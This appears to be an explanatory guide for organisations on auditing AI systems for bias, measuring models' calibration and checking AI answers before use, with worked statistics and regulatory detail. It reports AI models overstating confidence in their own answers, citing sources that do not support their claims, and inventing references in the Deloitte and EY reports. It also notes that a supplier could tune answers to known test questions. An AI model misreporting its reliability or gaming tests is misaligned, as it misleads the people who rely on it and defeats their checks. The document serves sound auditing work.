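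| Check | Trains a model | Adapts a model or adds documents | Buys a finished service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the original training data | Yes | No, must ask the supplier | No, must ask the supplier |
| Inspect added examples or documents | Yes | Yes | Only the data it submits |
| Measure accuracy for each subgroup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run paired tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the service accepts test cases |
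| Correct a fault | Retrain the model | Change the added data or instructions | Restrict its use or change supplier |

Answers alone can reveal a lot. Most of the hiring studies described earlier tested commercial models without seeing their training data.

### Checking the data

An employer might buy a service that shortlists job applicants and also connect a language model to its personnel policies to answer employees' questions. To check the policy documents, it could start with the list in the EU AI Act's rules on data, set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The list covers where the data came from, how people labelled, cleaned and updated it, what it is supposed to measure, and which gaps and biases it may contain.

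A document's origin matters because a draft policy or a union's proposal can look much like the rule the employer adopted. To check coverage, the employer can sort a random sample of employees' questions by topic and count the documents that cover each topic. If 15% of the questions come from night-shift staff and only 1% of the documents deal with their terms, the assistant will probably guess more often when answering them.

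Duplicates give some content too much weight. Forty copies of an old leave policy can push the single current version out of the search results. If a record in a model's training data is duplicated in the test data, the model may have memorised the answer, which would make its measured accuracy too high. Outdated records are easier to find if every document has a date and an owner. The employer can also ask the assistant about 20 rules that changed recently and count how many answers are out of date.

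If people labelled the data, the organisation needs to know who they were and what instructions they had. It can ask a second person to label 200 records without seeing the original labels, then compare the rate of disagreement across groups. Frequent disagreement suggests that the labels may be unreliable, but agreement is weak evidence that they are fair if both people share a prejudice.

For the shortlisting service, the employer can only put these questions to the supplier. A specific figure, such as the accuracy for applicants over 50, is more useful than a general assurance that the data is unbiased, because the employer can check the figure against its own tests.

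### Accuracy for each subgroup

Suppose experts assess 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and judge 50 in each group to be suitable. The shortlisting service's decisions match theirs for 80 applications in each group, so its accuracy is 80% for both. Its 20 mistakes about men are 10 rejections of suitable applicants and 10 shortlistings of unsuitable ones, while all 20 mistakes about women are rejections of suitable applicants. The service therefore rejects 40% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men.

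An organisation should count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately for each group, since a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. But it shouldn't react to every difference in a small group, because chance could explain even the 19-point differences that Yahia and colleagues found between models trained with different random seeds.

The employer can calculate these figures only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity, religion and health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this restriction in July 2026. Organisations that use an AI system, and not just the providers of high-risk ones, may now, in exceptional cases, use such data to detect and correct bias. They must keep the data secure, delete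 it once they have corrected the bias, and show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The regulation does not require anyone to make these checks.

### Testing pairs that differ only in a name

The employer can run paired tests without knowing real applicants' ethnicity or sex. It takes real applications, makes two versions of each that differ only in the name, and submits them separately. It should use many names, so that one unusual name can't determine the result, and choose names that are about equally common. In Wilson and Caliskan's earlier experiment, matching the names' frequency could reverse the apparent racial bias.

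Suppose the employer tests 500 pairs, with names typical of group A on one version and names typical of group B on the other.

| | B shortlisted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 180 | 40 |
| A rejected | 20 | 260 |

The service shortlisted 220 of the A versions (44%) and 200 of the B versions (40%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.91. Under the US four-fifths guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The service passes this test, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the guideline is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal agency which uses it calls it a rule of thumb.

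McNemar's test asks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the 440 pairs in which both versions had the same result, because they contain no evidence that the name mattered. If names had no effect, the other 60 pairs would split about evenly, with roughly 30 favouring each group. With $b$ pairs favouring A and $c$ favouring B, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} = 6.67.$$

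If the names made no difference, chance would produce a value at least this large only about 1% of the time (p about 0.01). The employer therefore has good evidence that the service favours A names.

The ratio compares the size of the gap with a conventional limit but doesn't account for chance. McNemar's test shows that the gap is probably real, but not how large it is. The best estimate of its size is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about one to seven. Among 10,000 applicants with B names, a four-point gap would mean 400 fewer people on the shortlist, which an employer that looked only at the guideline would miss.

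Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the employer had treated the results as two unrelated groups of 500, the same rates would have given a p-value of about 0.20, because differences between the résumés would have obscured the effect of the names.

The ratio also depends on how selective the service is. Selection rates of 10% and 6% differ by only four points, but their ratio is 0.60, which fails. In small samples, one person can decide whether a tool passes. Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the ratio with 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advancing, which gives exactly 0.8. If 39 women advanced instead, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

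A biased system can pass a paired test, as the medical spending program would have. The employer should therefore also compare selection rates for its real applicants, which is the purpose of the four-fifths guideline. A difference in these rates has more possible causes than a difference in a paired test, including real differences in qualifications, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias.

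Paired tests also work for the policy assistant. The employer can ask it the same question twice, once posing as a full-time employee and once as a part-time employee, and check that the answers differ only where the policy treats the two groups differently.

### Monitoring after release

A supplier can change a model at any time, sometimes without telling its customers. The employer can compare versions by rerunning a fixed set of test cases with known answers after every update. Suppose it has 1,000 questions for the policy assistant, 900 about office staff and 100 about night-shift staff. After an update, correct answers rise from 810 to 828 for office staff and fall from 85 to 75 for night-shift staff. Overall accuracy rises from 89.5% to 90.3%, so an employer that monitored only the average would miss the decline for night-shift staff.

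McNemar's test can also compare the two versions. If the update made 14 correct night-shift answers wrong and corrected 4 wrong ones, the statistic is 5.6 and p is about 0.02. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the employer should first ask the same version the questions twice to find out how many answers change without an update. It should keep the questions private, because a supplier that knew them could improve the answers to those questions without improving the system.

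A fixed test can't detect a change in the cases that people submit. The insurance assistant in the earlier example was right on 80% of home claims and 60% of farm claims. If farm claims rose from 30% of the total to 50%, its accuracy would fall from 74% to 70%, even though the model and its test results had not changed. To catch such changes, an organisation can record the mix of cases each month and add new types to the test.

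Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a form that fails for people with two surnames. They are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because a rejected applicant rarely knows the reason or how the system treated anyone else. The employer can use each plausible complaint to design a paired test.

### When outputs return as data

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect the data from which it or a later system learns. Suppose a city has 1,000 food inspections to allocate between two districts, and 10% of businesses in each district break the rules. The system starts by allocating 600 inspections to the north and 400 to the south, so the city finds 60 violations in the north and 40 in the south. If the system then allocates inspections in proportion to the violations found, it will repeat the 60:40 split indefinitely, and the records will appear to justify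 it. If it favours the apparently worse district more strongly, by allocating inspections in proportion to the square of the number of violations, the north's share will rise to 69% and then 84%.

Comparing violations per visit would expose the mistake, because the rate is 10% in both districts. Choosing some inspections at random would also provide data that doesn't depend on the system's earlier decisions.

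Human review can hide bias that passes from one AI model to the next. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people's choices closely followed those of a moderately biased AI. If an employer saved such choices as examples of human judgement and a supplier trained the next model on them, that model would learn the old bias from data that people appeared to have approved. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a similar risk in language. It cites research that links the rise of ChatGPT to changes in the words people use in conversation, which later models may learn and exaggerate.

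The policy assistant could also create a feedback loop if an employee saves one of its wrong answers in the policy folder, because it may later retrieve that answer and cite it as a source. The employer should label text and decisions that AI has influenced and keep them out of the collection or training data unless someone has checked them. It should also have people decide a random sample of cases without AI for comparison.

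### What New York's audits found

In July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 made bias audits compulsory for many hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, employers may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have given the required notices. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't prohibit a tool with a very low one.

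Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it covers their tools.

Many of the audits could reveal little about the employers that published them. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an audit may contain little or no data from the employer's own use of the tool. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants, and some of these used randomly generated scores, which can't show whether a tool is biased.

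Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If $s$ of the $n$ applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and $x$ applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

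If 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group were selected, and the group of 50 more applicants is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anything from 27% to 60%. In the worst case, where every unknown applicant belongs to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

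Even as published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but chance alone can produce such ratios. If a tool selects 40% of every group, and an audit compares ten groups of 50 applicants with one very large group, there is a 63% chance that at least one ratio will be below 0.8. The 53% figure is therefore not evidence that half the tools were discriminatory. The law's focus on ratios without a test for chance produces false alarms as well as false reassurance.

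Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city department had found one. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of a firm that sells the bias audits the law requires, that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. By November 2026 the department had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement of its rules in general.

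At the federal level, however, Wilson and Caliskan report that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, stopped investigating claims of disparate impact, the legal term for unintended harm to a group. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing such claims conflicts with the main law against employment discrimination.

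New York's experience shows that requiring a few published ratios, with little enforcement, produces few audits and poor ones. The studies don't show whether the law made hiring fairer, because they examined published documents, not hiring decisions before and after it took effect. But audits can work, as when researchers who had both patients' health records and the program's scores found the bias in the medical spending program and estimated the effect of correcting it.

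### The EU's rules on data and feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act requires more than Local Law 144, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

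Article 10 will require providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to examine their data for biases and gaps, and to take appropriate measures against the biases they find. The data must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people it will affect, and be as complete and accurate as the provider can make it. The Commission's online summary leaves out the limit to what the provider can achieve and says that data must be free of errors, although no large data set is.

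Article 15 will require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If a system continues to learn after its release, they will also have to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing its future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. This second duty would cover an allocation system that learns from each month's results, but not clearly a model that stays fixed until the supplier trains a replacement. However, Article 10 also requires providers to look for bias where outputs influence later inputs.

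The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the lighter duties of a business that only uses a high-risk system. The business must monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

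An organisation that adapts a general system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on a provider's full duties. The original supplier must then give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so an organisation should read the supplier's terms before adapting the system.

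Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers further copies of the same unchanged model. A private employer could therefore buy a shortlisting service in 2028 that Articles 10 and 15 don't cover. The employer would then have to get the accuracy figures and information about the data through its contract.

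## Can a model tell its users when to doubt it?

An organisation that knows where its system is weak can warn staff about a whole topic, such as farm claims. A warning on each doubtful answer would be more useful, because many answers on a weak topic are still right. Models can produce such warnings, but their confidence is often too high on the hardest questions.

### Three signals

A developer can read the probability that a model gives each token as it writes. This works well if the answer is a single letter. For longer answers, developers usually multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, which makes long answers look doubtful. Fifty tokens at 98% each give only 36%. The result also depends on the wording, since "£500" and "500 pounds" are the same answer but divide the probability between them.

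Written-out reasoning also makes token probabilities a less useful measure of confidence. Once a model has written "so the answer must be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and could not get usable token probabilities at all from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's models.

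When a user asks a model how sure it is, the reply is more generated text, and it resembles the way people talk about confidence. The ordinary chat models that Michael and colleagues tested gave a confidence level that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies.

The third signal is agreement among repeated answers. If a model answers the same question ten times and gives the same answer seven times, its confidence is 70%. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) calls this consistency and points out that such methods need more computation as the number of answers grows. With only ten answers, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points. A low temperature setting also makes the answers agree more often than the model's underlying probabilities justify.

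| Signal | Access needed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The supplier must provide them | Depend on wording and length; distorted by written-out reasoning |
| Stated confidence | None beyond ordinary use | Often too high on hard questions; usually a round number |
| Agreement among answers | None, but each answer costs money | Depends on temperature; misses errors the model repeats |

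All three signals can fail together. A model that has learned a widely copied wrong dose can assign it a high probability, state high confidence in it and repeat it every time. The signals measure how strongly the model favours an answer, which is good evidence that the answer is correct only if the training data was right. A second model that learned from the same pages may make the same mistake. Ermilova and colleagues compare a small model's output with a larger "expert" model's, but they do not treat the expert as a source of truth.

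### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their planned analyses in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

The gap depended on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On easier questions about science and reading passages, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

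Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers created LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached. It guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability. For a guess $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, about a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, it is

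$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age.

When guesses had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%. When guesses could be up to 20 years off, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. An organisation can't correct this by subtracting nine points from the model's confidence in every answer, because that would worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

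Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On LifeEval, their calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The correlation between confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models were also mostly newer, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

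LifeEval is also an unusually favourable test, because anyone can see that a one-year margin is harder than a 20-year one. A question about an obscure insurance clause may contain no such clue to its difficulty. The researchers left out 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic questions from 230 to 86.

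### More confidence in its own answers

Chat systems label each passage of a conversation as coming from the user or the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this label affects a model's confidence in an answer. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and presented each possible answer twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's. Each time, they asked how confident the model was that the answer was right.

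Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

The main test exaggerates the problem because it presented all four options as the model's answers, including ones the model would never have chosen. On MMLU questions without options, the average differences were smaller but still substantial, at 8 to 20 points.

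A user can use this effect by pasting the answer into a new conversation as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, presenting answers as the user's reduced the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the reduction was only 6 to 8 points. Even when the answers appeared to be the user's, the models remained overconfident. Their confidence in a question's four options should have added up to 100% but came to between 135% and 243%.

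The same study found that post-training makes a model's internal probabilities less reliable. Before post-training, the six models averaged 68% accuracy on MMLU with a calibration error of 6 points. Afterwards, in the normal chat format, accuracy was 73% and the calibration error was 22 points.

### Confidence from internal activity

Subramani and colleagues developed ACUTE, a method that estimates confidence from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it writes. They run the model on tasks with known answers, record its activations, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether each answer was right. The confidence estimate for a new answer is the classifier's probability that the answer is right.

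They score an estimate by how well it separates answers that are safe to use from those that need checking. If $\tau$ is the confidence above which a user accepts an answer unchecked, the score is

$$\frac{(1-\tau)\,R_{\text{used}} + \tau\,W_{\text{checked}}}{(1-\tau)\,R + \tau\,W}.$$

Here $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $R_{\text{used}}$ is the number of right answers above the threshold, and $W_{\text{checked}}$ is the number of wrong answers at or below it. A perfect estimate scores 1. The table shows the average over all thresholds for six small open models.

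| Estimate | Multiple choice | Commands to other software | Summaries of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities, corrected using past accuracy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, best version for each task | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The simple correction had about as low a calibration error as ACUTE, largely because it moved every estimate towards the model's average accuracy. ACUTE's estimates varied more from answer to answer, which made them more useful for deciding which answers to check. ACUTE hardly helped with summaries, which counted as right if they shared enough wording with a reference summary.

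ACUTE needs few labelled examples. On one model's software commands, it did better with 25 than the simple correction did with 1,000. But it requires access to the model's activations, so customers of a closed service can use it only if the supplier offers it. Its classifier also learns from the labelled examples, so it may well treat a widely repeated falsehood like a familiar fact if none of the examples involves such a falsehood.

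### Declining to answer

A model can also warn users by declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this on difficult factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

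$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions declined}}.$$

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gave it as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The formula for these figures leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so they are higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and was partly right or declined on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it did not answer correctly, or about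 57%.

The rate can rise when a model makes fewer mistakes. If a model improves from 60% right, 20% wrong and 20% declined to 80% right, 12% wrong and 8% declined, its rate rises from 50% to 60%. A low rate isn't evidence that a model knows much, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, at 8%.

Between models with similar knowledge, however, a difference in hallucination rate matters a great deal to users. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right and never give a partly right answer. Of the answers users receive, 28% are wrong if the model's hallucination rate is 59%, compared with fewer than 3% if the rate is 4%.

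Figures from different sources may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gave GPT-6 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same day, according to Fortune (2026). A buyer should ask which questions a supplier used and what it divided the errors by.

### How people respond to displayed confidence

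*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how a confidence label affects people's decisions. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles. The label matched whether the advice was right for eight puzzles (high and right, or low and wrong), contradicted it for seven, and was medium for the other five.

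The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched the advice's correctness. The gain was 2 points when the label contradicted it, which could be due to chance.

The researchers calculated the ratio of rejections to acceptances of correct advice among people who had first answered wrongly. It was 0.53 when the advice was labelled high-confidence and 5.96 when it was labelled low-confidence. A similar measure, of how often people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice, was 0.46 with a high-confidence label and 0.14 with a low-confidence one. In this experiment, labelling correct advice low-confidence therefore did at least as much to make people reject it as labelling wrong advice high-confidence did to make them accept it.

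Participants also rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale, giving high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Ratings depended much less on whether the label matched the advice's correctness (2.21 compared with 2.09). Users' satisfaction with a confidence display is therefore a poor test of whether it works.

The 20-point gain is larger than a real display would achieve, because it comes only from puzzles where the label was right. The average gain over all 15 puzzles with a high or low label was about 12 points. Nobody received advice without a label, so the study can't show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, and differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

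Labels that overstate an AI's confidence may sometimes help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was could improve users' accuracy. People often give good advice too little weight, and an exaggerated label can offset this. But it would also increase users' trust in wrong answers.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* suggests asking chatbots how confident they are and treating low confidence as a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. How well this works depends on the model. In the rheumatology tests described earlier, most of GPT-6 Luna's less confident answers in Spanish were right. A low confidence score is a good reason to check an answer, but not to assume it is wrong.

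### Testing a display before staff see it

A confidence display helps if its labels separate right answers from wrong ones on the user's own tasks, and if the user can check the doubtful ones. It misleads if a "high" label changes meaning from topic to topic. Steyvers and colleagues found that matching a model's wording to its internal confidence improved users' judgement, but this cannot help on a topic where the internal confidence is wrong.

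An organisation can test a model's confidence labels before any employee sees them. The insurer, for example, could run its assistant on 300 closed claims, ask for its confidence with exactly the same method used for the display, and compare the labels with experts' decisions.

| Label | Home claims | Right | Farm claims | Right | All claims | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 92% | 50 | 64% | 200 | 85% |
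| Low | 60 | 50% | 40 | 55% | 100 | 52% |

The labels seem to work well overall but are nearly useless on farm claims, where the nine-point difference between high and low could be due to chance. An employee who learned from home claims that "high" means about 92% would be badly overconfident about farm claims.

In the earlier example, using a right answer unchecked saves £100, and using a wrong one loses £900. If staff used every high-confidence answer unchecked, the insurer would save £17,000 on the 170 right ones and lose £27,000 on the 30 wrong ones. If they did so only for home claims, it would save £13,800 and lose £10,800, a net gain of £3,000. The insurer should therefore show the label for home claims and, for farm claims, replace it with an instruction to check the answer. Because the gain depends on only 12 wrong answers, the insurer should confirm the result on new claims before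 making this change.

The insurer should then test the display on its staff, because even accurate labels may not improve their decisions. It can show the labels to a random half of the staff and compare how often each half accepts right and wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong answers from 69% to 55%, it would need about 185 wrong answers in each half, or about 700 answers in total per half at the assistant's usual error rate of 26%. A smaller trial could still detect a display that makes staff reject many right answers.

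The insurer should repeat at least the first test whenever the model changes, which can happen quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. According to Artificial Analysis, the new model's hallucination rate was 54%, down from 60% for the old one, and its accuracy was eight points higher.

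## How should answers be checked before they are used?

A confidence label can show an employee which answers to doubt, but someone still has to find out whether those answers are right. The organisation has to decide what to check, what to compare it with, who should check it and how much to spend. For example, an answer about an insurance claim may contain a quotation from the policy, a sum of money and a judgement about what the policy means, each of which needs a different check.

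| Check | Compare the answer with | Who can do it | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited source | The relevant passage | Any careful reader | Minutes per claim | Errors in the source |
| Recalculate | The original figures | Anyone with a spreadsheet | Minutes | Wrong figures at the start |
| Ask an expert who has not seen the answer | Her own answer | A specialist | Often hours | Mistakes that experts share |
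| Ask a second model | Another model's answer | Anyone | Pennies | Mistakes that models share |

Having the expert decide the whole claim herself costs more than having her approve the assistant's decision, but it produces an opinion that the assistant has not influenced.

### Working links and unsupported claims

A working link is poor evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Another model then compared each claim with the cited page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

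The researchers also counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page did not mention it, so an unsupported claim can still be true. They were also strict in applying a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. But a reader who relies on a citation needs the page to support the claim, and often it does not. Even for the best model, a random sample of ten claims would include at least one unsupported claim about 93% of the time.

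More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of sources therefore doesn't show that a report is reliable. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) similarly found no clear link between how often six chatbots cited sources and how accurate they were, although six chatbots are too few to rule out a link.

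### Two reports with invented sources

In July 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a review of the computer system that automates welfare penalties in Australia. The review cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

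In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its team had used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. The staff had been trained to compare AI output with the sources. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

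The client also missed a warning sign. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that an official listed several broken links as "formatting issues" three days before the final report. Some were broken only by a stray space in the address. Fixing the links would not have exposed the invented books, which had no links. An academic who knew the field noticed the errors and contacted a journalist.

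In its first correction, Deloitte replaced six footnotes citing an invented book with citations to a single real chapter. It gave no page numbers, so a reader still can't tell whether the chapter supports all six passages. Checking the report's roughly 140 footnotes properly, at ten minutes each, would have taken one person about 23 hours and cost little compared with the refund. The errors do not prove that the review's findings were wrong, and the department said the substance of the findings had not changed.

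In 2026, EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. According to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*, 16 of the report's 27 sources were invented or misattributed, or had dead links. That count comes from GPTZero, which sells a citation checker and so has an interest in such findings. EY said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that the report was not part of any client work.

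Some of the errors could be found with simple arithmetic. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* points out that the report valued all loyalty points at $200 billion in one place and the unused points alone at $200 billion in another. The report also said that 30–50% of points go unused, so if the first figure were right, the unused points would be worth at most $100 billion.

One of the invented sources, a report attributed to the consultancy McKinsey, had appeared in a blog post six months earlier. Someone who searched for its title could have found that post and taken it as confirmation. GPTZero also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeated claims from the EY report. A checker should look for the original on the publisher's own site, since two pages that agree may have copied the same mistake.

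A checker can ask a named organisation whether claims about it are true. In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, the NHS and others said that its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

### One right reply is weak evidence

A model that answers one question correctly may still get similar questions wrong. Many people nevertheless test a model with a question they can already answer, then trust it with similar ones if the reply is right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. The study gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families, each with four versions of the same task.

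The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries. The researchers then counted a family as passed only if a model was right on all 16 tries, four for each version. By this standard, the five models averaged 86%. One right reply barely changes that figure:

$$P(\text{all 16 right} \mid \text{one right}) = \frac{P(\text{all 16 right})}{P(\text{one right})} \approx \frac{0.858}{0.969} = 0.89$$

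The chance of a perfect record rises only from 86% to 89%, because a model that sometimes fails at a task still gets most tries right.

These figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary work, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, but they do suggest how to run a better trial. About half of the failures to reach a perfect record came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and repeating such a question would not expose the error. Changing the question's details reveals more, because in most of the families where a leading model failed, it failed on only one of the four versions.

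### Why a second model can make the same mistake

A second model would be an excellent check if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of false claims, so the second model catches 95% of the first one's errors. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, both accept the same 5%, and the second catches only half of the first one's errors.

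Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3, both models in the example accept about 2.5% of false claims, and the second catches 75% of the first one's errors.

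Different models can make the same errors because their developers train them on many of the same web pages. Two models may have learned the same widely copied falsehood, or may both lack the same rare fact and make the same plausible guess. Similar post-training could also lead models to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much the errors of more than 350 models overlapped. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The study did not test whether shared training data was the cause.

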